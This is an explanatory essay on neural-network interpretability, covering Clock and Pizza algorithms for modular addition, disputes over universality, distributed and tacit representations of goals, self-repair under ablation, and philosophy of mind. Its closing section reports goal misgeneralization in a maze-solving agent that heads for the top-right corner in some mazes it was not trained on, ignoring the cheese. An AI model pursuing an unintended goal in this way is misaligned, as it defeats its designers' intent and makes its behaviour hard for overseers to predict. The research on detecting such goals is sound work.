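A network using the Clock method gives each number a position on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means adding 300 degrees and 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported this method in 2023 in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. To add two angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.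 A transformer can multiply using attention, a component that adjusts how much weight each input gets.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, described another method, which needs only sums and absolute values. The Pizza method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, which are at 300 and 90 degrees, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, because 300 degrees is the same direction as −60, and 15 is halfway between −60 and 90. The network doubles this to get 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 on a clock. Their midpoint is on the other side of the center, at 195 degrees, and doubling it gives 390, which is the same direction as 30. All the pairs with a given sum have midpoints on one line through the center, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

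Both methods give a score to every candidate answer c, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. For inputs a and b the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The angle between neighboring numbers, w, is 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. For 10 + 3, the Clock formula gives the correct answer, 1, a score of 1. It gives the answer 2 a score of 0.87 and the answer 7 a score of −1. The Pizza formula multiplies these scores by |cos 105°|, or about 0.26, which is the distance from the center of a circle of radius 1 to the midpoint between 10 and 3. The correct answer still scores highest, but its lead is only about a quarter as large. For 6 + 7 the factor is 0.97, so the lead barely shrinks.

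The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, where the extra factor is cos 90° = 0, so every answer scores zero. The same is true of 2 and 8. The correct answer is 8 for the first pair and 10 for the second, but both pairs have the same midpoint, so a later step that receives only the midpoint can't distinguish them.

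### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition with modulus 59. One design was an ordinary transformer with a single layer. The other was the same except that its attention was constant, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both designs learned to place the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but two measurements suggested that they used different algorithms:

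- **Gradient symmetry** compares the effect on a score of slightly moving the point for a with the effect of slightly moving the point for b. In the Pizza method only the midpoint matters, so the effects should match. The symmetry was 99.37% in the network with constant attention and 33.36% in the ordinary transformer.
- **Distance irrelevance** is low if the score of the correct answer depends heavily on how far apart a and b are, as it does in the Pizza formula. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 in the ordinary transformer.

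Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get very low scores. The network with constant attention ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once, which made up for these low scores. Each copy arranged the numbers around a circle in a different order, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

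Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock at a certain strength, which was higher for wider networks. A small change in design seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same task, which looked like a clear case of multiple realization and a counterexample to strong universality. But the two algorithms did not account for all the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, such as lines and looping curves, for later study.

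### The case for a single algorithm

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the known solutions are all versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

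This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split this way, but circles can still provide approximate clues. In the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, one circle puts numbers 7 apart next to each other, and another does the same for numbers 20 apart. If the correct answer is 10, the first circle also gives high scores to 3 and 17, and the second to 30 and 49. The network adds the scores from the circles. By the Clock formula, 10 gets 1 from both, while 17 gets 0.99 from the first but −0.62 from the second. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They proved that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks followed this pattern if they learned their own positions for the numbers or had more than one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).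 Networks with neither feature used far more circles, about half the modulus.

They also examined individual neurons. In the first layer, nearly every neuron received a signal close to the sum of two waves, one depending on a and the other on b. Over a wide range of training settings, the network still got every answer right when they replaced the neurons' real signals with fitted waves. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add waves that depend on a + b.

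McCracken and colleagues accepted that networks differ, and described the earlier findings as different realizations of one template. They compared their algorithm to a standard method of searching a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures. This is multiple realization in the philosophers' sense, with the template as the higher-level state. They placed the template at Marr's top level, but his middle level, the level of the algorithm, seems a better fit because the template outlines how the network finds the sum.

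In December 2025, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, that the Clock and Pizza designs use equivalent representations and therefore the same algorithm (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped all the first-layer neurons that used the same circle and studied each group as a whole, rather than one neuron at a time. They gave the network all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers and recorded the signal reaching each neuron in the group. In a group of 100 neurons, for example, each pair becomes a point in 100-dimensional space, and one can then examine the shape the 3,481 points form.

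They proved that if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and training treats the two inputs alike, the points should almost always form one of two shapes. If the two waves of each neuron are aligned, the points form a flat disc, which consists of the midpoints from the Pizza method at twice the scale. If the waves are not aligned, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. The Clock method should instead arrange the 3,481 pairs in a circle, because it would put all pairs with the same sum at the same point.

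Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of Clock and the other of Pizza. In both, the points formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks, recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most, and compared the distributions of these pairs across designs, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same. The two transformer designs differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, but each differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock circuit could exist in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

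This is strong evidence against the original account of the Clock network's first layer, because it comes from the network meant to illustrate the method. The evidence that the two transformer designs are the same throughout is weaker. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetry for every combination of inputs and answer, the two designs differed by 0.775, which they class as a very strong difference. No single measurement always distinguished the designs, but the distributions were clearly different. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformer received an additional signal that depends on the sum a + b, because attention does a little multiplication. The two designs appear to share their main mechanism, with attention making a small additional contribution in the ordinary transformer.

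The same experiments may contain a better example of two mechanisms. The network that receives the numbers side by side forms a torus instead of a disc. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1,7) and (2,8) fall on the same point of the disc but on different points of the torus. A network with a torus should therefore have no special difficulty with opposite numbers, even if it has only one circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because flattening a torus in the right direction produces the disc. But flattening loses information, and this changes which sums are hard for the mechanism.

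After the reversal, multiple realization still holds, but at a finer level of description. All these networks put the numbers on several circles and choose the answer with the most combined support from the circles, so at that level they share a mechanism. Some of them differ, though, in whether the first layer keeps the two inputs separate, and this affects how they work.

### Same algorithm, different circuits

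With modulus 97, a network could separate the 97 possible answers best by spreading them over 96 dimensions, yet separately trained networks place them on a circle, which needs only two. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, attribute this to weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. They calculate that a circle's advantage in needing smaller weights grows with the number of answers, while the benefit of better separation stays below a fixed limit, so the circle is the better solution when there are enough answers. This resembles Block's point that the demands of a job and the pressures of selection leave few good solutions. However, the theory describes a network with one circle, and most of the networks in the other studies used several.

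Two networks may use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, the procedure that decides how to change each weight after an error. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same circle-based algorithm. With a standard rule, the strength of outgoing connections was spread as widely as if about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer took part equally. When the researchers adjusted the rule so that every neuron received a correction of the same size, that number rose to about 254. Accuracy on new sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

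Networks that spread the computation across many neurons lost less performance when the experimenters deleted neurons at random. Networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using neurons that had been idle. Because both kinds used the same algorithm, a researcher could learn it by studying either one, but could be badly wrong in assuming that damage would affect the other in the same way.

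### The dispute over permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to find that single permutation. They argued that the networks turn each of the two permutations into a matrix, a square table of numbers, then multiply the matrices and score every possible answer by how well it matches the product. The Clock method is a special case in which each matrix is a rotation, since multiplying two rotations adds their angles.

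Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic sets of matrices that can represent these permutations. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the networks used different sets from this list, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup but found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They argued that the networks sort permutations into sets. For example, one set contains the even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, and another contains the odd ones. A neuron might receive +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for the second permutation. The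 total is zero if both are even or both are odd, which is exactly when the combined permutation is even. Other neurons use narrower sets, such as all permutations that put item 1 in fifth place. Enough of these neurons together narrow the answer to one permutation.

Much of the evidence for matrices also fits this account, because the two descriptions are mathematically related. Stander and colleagues tested theirs by intervening in 128 networks. If it is right, reversing the signs of both signals should do no harm, because a total of zero stays zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to 0% when they reversed only one. These neurons normally output nothing when their total is negative. When the researchers made them output the absolute value instead, the networks' error, already tiny, shrank further, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

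Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain precisely how the neurons combine to produce an answer. They proposed a fuller explanation and used it to prove, without checking every input, that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Their explanation held for 55 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, and for those the proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7%. The other 45 networks may use a variant of the mechanism or something quite different. McCracken and colleagues expect that groups like those of Stander and colleagues, in an exact or approximate form, will explain all tasks of this type, but the evidence so far supports a family of related mechanisms better than a single one.

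### Do large models converge?

Large language models can also do arithmetic on a clock, but they may do it differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, uses one mechanism for base-10 addition whether a problem is about months, weekdays or hours. A small network trained only on a 12-hour clock would not need to learn base-10 addition. The other tasks a network has to learn can therefore affect which mechanism it uses for a given function.

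Nobody can yet work out the whole algorithm of a large model, so researchers more often compare models' representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in design or one learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues measured whether different models place similar items close together. For example, one could take 1,000 captioned photographs and find the ten nearest neighbors of each photograph in a vision model and of each caption in a language model. The more the two lists overlap, the more alike the representations are. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), similarity rose with the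 models' performance on other tasks, but researchers still disagree about what the models are converging on.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested this evidence more strictly in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that similarity scores can rise merely because the models are larger or because researchers compare many layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see how much similarity would appear by chance. After the correction, most of the growth in overall similarity with model size disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which items they placed near each other, but there was no comparable increase in similarity in the distances between those neighbors.

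*Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbors collapses when the set of items is much larger, and inferred that models share only a coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces at least part of this collapse to how the overlap is measured. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbors of a picture of a dog might be other dogs. Among ten million, they might all be dogs of the same breed on a beach. Matching on the ten nearest neighbors therefore requires much finer agreement between models as the set grows.

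These results conflict less than they seem to, because each test uses a different standard of similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which differences between representations to ignore. The hypothesis is generally false if two models must agree on exact distances, but it has considerable support if they need only agree on which items are close together. Whether the disc and the torus count as one mechanism or two also depends on which differences are ignored.

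### From a function to a goal

Researchers can confirm that two networks compute the same modular sum by trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs, but they cannot confirm in this way that two agents have the same goal. Both agents may reach the cheese in every training maze and then go to different places in a new one, which would mean that their goals were different all along. Researchers therefore have to establish that two agents share a goal before asking whether different mechanisms carry it.

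The variation among networks probably carries over to goals. Two networks can use the same algorithm for modular addition with different circles, so a probe trained on a circle in one network may not work on the other. Modular addition has an unusually rigid structure, which favors circles. Unless a goal similarly restricts how networks represent it, there is little reason to expect its representations to be more uniform.

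Convergence carries over less easily to goals. Agents that learn the same maze may well develop similar maps because they face the same walls and corridors. But a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it both need to know where the cheese is, so they could have identical maps and opposite goals. They would differ in how they use the map to choose a move. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related argument that similar internal structures are not enough to establish what two models represent. The Platonic hypothesis has mostly been about models of images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to ask whether it also holds for models that predict the results of actions, which are closer to what an agent with a goal would need.

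## How a goal can be spread over a network

When researchers call a goal "distributed" over a network, they can mean several things, with very different consequences for anyone trying to find it. A unit, or neuron, is an element of a network that computes one activation. If an agent reliably goes to the cheese, there are four ways its network might carry that goal:

- One unit carries the goal. Switching that unit off removes the goal and leaves everything else alone.
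- One direction across many units carries the goal. Each of those units also helps to represent other things.
- Several mechanisms carry the goal. Each can bring the agent to the cheese without the others, which is redundancy.
- Nothing carries the goal, which is tacit and shows only in the agent's behavior.

These conditions can occur together. For example, two redundant mechanisms might each use a different direction. Only a purely tacit goal has no representation for a researcher to find.

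Trained networks sometimes come close to using a single unit for a function. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing a single neuron's activation to the value it takes for the opposite kind of statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. In each of the other three models, changing two neurons removed between 53.9% and 56.6%. The rest of the preference, almost half in each model, depended on other parts of the network.

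### Patterns over many units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. A network that uses distributed representations stores a new pattern by changing many connections very slightly. Each connection helps store many patterns, so no pattern is stored in a single place.

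One benefit is that the network generalizes automatically. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections also affects similar patterns, including the one for gorillas, so it will predict that gorillas like onions too. When the facts are unrelated, the same effect is harmful, and Hinton and colleagues call it interference. A network can avoid interference by using perpendicular patterns, but then it loses the generalization.

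Spreading a representation over many units can also make it more precise. Suppose 100 units represent the location of a piece of cheese in a square room. A local scheme could divide the room into a 10 × 10 grid with one unit for each square, which distinguishes ten positions along a line across the room. In what Hinton and colleagues call coarse coding, each unit responds to cheese anywhere in a large zone, and the zones overlap. If 100 circular zones are scattered at random, each with a radius of one-fifth of the room's width, then in most places the cheese activates about a dozen units. Each of these units alone narrows down the location only slightly. But if the cheese moves in a straight line across the middle of the room, it enters or leaves a zone nearly 70 times, and the set of active units changes each time. Together, the active units therefore locate the cheese much more precisely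 than the grid does.

The accuracy a of this scheme depends on the number of units n, the radius r of their zones and the number of dimensions k:

a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

In two dimensions, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. An edge's position and orientation in three-dimensional space can take six numbers to describe, and with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32.

Coarse coding works only when few things are present at once. If several pieces of cheese lie close together, they activate many of the same units, and the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another. Neighboring locations also tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network, because they share most of their active units. This is useful in an open room, where cheese one step further left requires almost the same move, but less useful in a maze, where cheese just behind a wall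 may require a completely different route.

### Reading a goal from a pattern

A goal can be spread over units and still be easy to read. Take a network with two units in which the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents the goal of reaching the cheese and the direction (−0.8, 0.6) represents something unrelated, such as the brightness of the room. If both are present at strength 1, the activations are the sum of the two directions, (−0.2, 1.4). Neither number reveals the goal by itself, because different mixtures of goal and brightness can produce the same activation in a unit. But the weighted sum for the goal direction is

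0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = −0.12 + 1.12 = 1,

which is exactly the strength of the goal. Without the goal, the activations are (−0.8, 0.6) and the same calculation gives 0. Brightness has no effect on the result because the two directions are perpendicular.

Intervening on the direction works equally well. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the activations removes the goal and leaves the brightness at 1. Switching off units one at a time is misleading. Setting the first unit to zero gives a goal reading of 1.12 and a brightness reading of 0.84. Setting the second to zero gives −0.12 and 0.16. A researcher might conclude that the second unit carries both features and the first almost nothing, when both units help to represent both features.

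The hard part is finding the right direction among all the possible ones. Researchers have found directions for some features of real networks, including character traits in language models.

A network can also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, so any third direction must overlap with at least one of them. If the direction (1, 0) represents a cat, the calculation for the goal gives 0.6 when only the cat is present. This false reading is another form of interference.

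The network can reduce the problem by spacing the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present alone, it reads 1 and the others read −0.5, which the network can remove by setting negative readings to zero. But when two features are present, each reads 0.5, and when all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out, leaving both activations at zero. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned to use superposition when features were rarely present together. Coarse coding also requires that features rarely be present together.

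Larger networks can hold a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, because two random directions across 4,096 activations typically overlap by only about 1/64. These small overlaps can still add up. If 1,000 other features were present at strength 1 in random directions, their combined interference would typically be about half as strong as the goal itself. A probe that reads a goal accurately in ordinary situations could therefore fail when an unusual number of other features are active.

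### Layers that compensate for one another

Researchers study redundancy by ablation, which means removing a part of a network to see what changes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used it on a language model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played, which the model should complete with "baseball". The model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers measured each layer's importance to the top word's score in two ways:

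- They calculated the layer's direct contribution, which is how much its own output adds to the score.
- They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured how far the score fell.

For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though later layers might also have needed the missing output. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers of another type, which normally lowered the top word's score, lowered it less.

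In the middle of the network, the two kinds of change together made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer contributed 10 points directly, removing it would lower the total by only about 3. The size of the direct contribution was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation.

This model learned to compensate even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason networks do this. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training may sometimes damage parts of a network by accident, which would push the network to become robust, but they did not test this.

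Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on a smaller scale and in ordinary text. They replaced the output of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. Many heads in the later layers showed this compensation, called self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between heads and even between words. Sometimes the correct word's score rose after the intervention. They therefore rejected any simple rule that late heads recover 70% of their effect.

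They also found that normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, may account for 30% of the compensation. As a simplified example, suppose two heads produce the activations 3 and 4. Their combined length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the first head, the length falls to 4 and the second activation becomes 1 after normalization. The second head now has more influence, although its output hasn't changed. Normalization seems to matter less in other cases. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false experiments, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

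### Backups or brakes

The best-known example of backup parts comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for choosing "Mary" over "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the difference between the two names' scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

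Gong and colleagues proved that measuring individual parts of an intact network may not be enough to distinguish a completely inactive backup from a part that does nothing useful. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, first with the main heads present and then without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The backups no longer stood out when, instead of the main heads, the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

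Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such heads are really inactive until they are needed. They changed the signal from their most important neurons gradually and measured how other parts responded. A part's contribution to the right answer followed an approximately straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is the strength of the part's response to the signal, and "own" is what the part contributes when there is no signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The part then contributes −1 in the intact network and +1 when the signal is gone. It opposes the main signal in the intact network and stops when the signal disappears, but to an experimenter who compared only those two cases, the loss would seem to have switched on a helper.

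Of the 81 parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. The researchers fitted each line at three signal strengths and tested it at two intermediate strengths left out of the fit. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range of the part's contribution. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same kind of line, and all seven opposed the main heads.

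Other evidence suggests that parts of a network oppose one another in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighboring layers add to the activations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. In five of the seven model families studied, neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The correction was stronger when the previous layer's output was stronger. Removing a layer's output should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair.

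Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues agree that these parts look different after an ablation, but disagree about what the parts were doing before it. Measurements at intermediate strengths favor Ahmad and colleagues' account. Such measurements are needed because comparing only the present and removed states cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. However, most of them come from true-or-false judgments, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not fit.

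The disagreement affects what counts as redundancy. If a car's brake eases off as its engine weakens, the car slows less than expected, even though it has no second engine. Similarly, a part of the network that only stops opposing a mechanism is not another mechanism for the same job.

### Why removal tests can mislead

If an agent has two mechanisms that can each take it to the cheese, it will still get there if either one is removed, so neither seems to matter. Only removing both shows that the agent needs at least one of them.

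Researchers can also run the agent on an input that prevents it from heading for the cheese, then restore one part's activations from a successful run. If either mechanism is enough on its own, restoring either one will help. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that restoring parts finds all the alternatives here, while damaging them finds only the output. If both mechanisms are necessary, the opposite is true, so researchers need both tests. Experiments in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) support using both, since searches that only damaged parts found less complete circuits than searches that also restored them.

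Redundancy also isn't universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things, in each of four models. When the researchers removed the circuit and searched what remained, they found no compact circuit that could do the same job. They acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

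### The queen that comes out early

Dennett gave the standard example of a tacit goal in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no representation of anything like "get the queen out early".

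A chess program might tend to bring out its queen without having any rule about queens. If the program gives a position one point for every square its pieces can reach, moves that bring out the queen will often score well, because the queen can reach many squares once it leaves its starting position.

This makes the goal hard to find and remove. A probe might predict an early queen move from the program's count of squares, but that would not show that the program represents the goal. Changing the scoring rule could keep the queen at home, but it would also change how the program moves its bishops and rooks. Changing only the queen's behavior would require adding a new rule.

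Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system can follow rules it does not represent, but it must represent the thoughts that the rules operate on. In computer terms, a program may be implicit in how the machine works, but the data it processes must be explicit. If a chess program weighed bringing out the queen against protecting the king, it would have to represent both options. The queen's early moves involve no such comparison, so Fodor did not treat them as a typical case of acting on a desire.

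This reply protects Fodor's theory by narrowing the cases it covers. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, objected that Fodor had not shown why the usefulness of talking about beliefs and desires implies matching states inside the head. But he thought Fodor's assumption was worth adopting as a research strategy. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as simple, separate items, even though the molecular details turned out to be messier. The same strategy makes sense with networks. A researcher can first look for a separate representation of the goal, then consider whether the goal is tacit if careful searches fail.

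### Do beliefs and desires need separate parts?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some kinds of distributed network leave no room for beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to her office. According to common sense, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant. This makes sense only if the two desires are separate states, each of which can act without the other. According to common sense, someone can also wake from a nap having forgotten only where the car keys are.

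Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 statements about animals as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and one output unit, which gave a number close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. It also classified some new statements correctly, including "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). They trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Many weights throughout the two networks differed, and no single part of Network B represented the new statement.

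They drew two conclusions. First, many of the network's weights and units take part in every judgment, so it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a role in a particular one. Second, countless networks could store that information without sharing any feature that a theory of weights and units could describe. Following a suggestion from Fodor, they called these networks a "chaotically disjunctive set", which recalls Kim's argument about jade.

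They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, and if the networks are theories of the mind itself rather than of the machinery that implements it, then beliefs and desires probably do not exist, just as phlogiston, which chemists once thought was released in burning, does not exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work like these networks. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs could argue in reverse and conclude that human memory does not work this way. Hinton and colleagues regarded distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract theories of memory, so they would not have accepted the second condition for such representations in general.

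### Replies from Clark and Smolensky

The philosopher Andy Clark replied in 1990 that networks can have much in common even if their individual weights look unrelated. Researchers can record the activation patterns that various inputs produce and group similar patterns together. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its patterns formed separate groups for vowels and consonants. Versions that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but much the same groups.

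This is a good answer to the claim that the networks form a chaotic set, but it helps less with Alice because activation patterns are temporary. Ramsey and colleagues had already objected that people believe kangaroos are marsupials even when they are not thinking about kangaroos, whereas a network has an activation pattern only while it processes an input. They also considered identifying a belief with the network's lasting tendency to produce a pattern, but rejected this because the same weights support all such tendencies, so they could not see how one tendency might act while another stayed idle.

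Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist whose description of these networks Ramsey and colleagues had used, replied in 1995 that the lasting weights do have properties that correspond to beliefs, if one considers many weights together. For example, in the code that Ramsey and colleagues used, "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the 16 input units. An even simpler network, with no hidden units, accepts the statement if the weights from those eight units add up to more than a certain threshold. All such networks that accept the statement therefore share a precise property, however different their individual weights are. But this property describes only how a network responds to the statement. More work is needed to show that the property can cause some judgments and play no part in others.

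Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on the tacit condition, or something very close to it, because a distributed representation is not enough. They reason that because every weight helps to store many propositions, no proposition has a separate state. The two-unit example shows that this does not follow. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) represents Alice's desire to send e-mail and (−0.8, 0.6) her desire to see her assistant. Both units are involved in both desires, yet an experimenter can subtract either desire and see whether she still goes to the office. The experimenter can also remove the e-mail desire permanently, leaving the other intact, by adjusting the weights that feed the two units so that they never produce anything along the e-mail direction.

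Superposition makes desires less separate but does not merge them completely. If the same two units also represent a third desire in the direction (1, 0), removing the component along the e-mail direction reduces the third desire's strength from 1 to 0.64. An experimenter can measure this side effect and decide whether it is small enough to treat the desires as separate causes.

Redundancy fits the common-sense view even better. In Alice's case, one desire causes the trip, and another would have caused it if the first had been absent. Gong and colleagues describe main heads and their backups in the same way, although those heads select names and do not represent desires.

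Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks like theirs turned out to contain hidden but separate representations. They thought critics had to show that such representations were likely. Directions found in later networks make separate representations considerably more likely, at least for some features. But a particular goal may still lack a separate representation, like the chess program's tendency to move its queen early, even if other features in the same network have directions.

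## Goals found inside agents that navigate mazes and grids

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed search for a goal inside a trained agent. It studied a real version of the cheese-seeking mouse. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, they always put the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The paper tested the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it headed for the top-right corner instead.

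Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The maze agent's training did not distinguish "get the cheese" from "go to the top-right corner", because both led to nearly the same place.

### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three features of each maze was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese in these cases:

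- The cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line.
- The cheese was only a few steps from the decision square.
- The cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, even if walls made the walk longer.

Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced the model's accuracy the most, to 75.9%. Accuracy stayed near 82% without either of the other features. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is odd, because an agent that only pursues reward as quickly as possible should respond to the number of steps instead. Mini and colleagues suggested that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is modest, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and this distance had no measurable effect in 3 of 13 networks trained with the cheese in corner blocks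 of different sizes.

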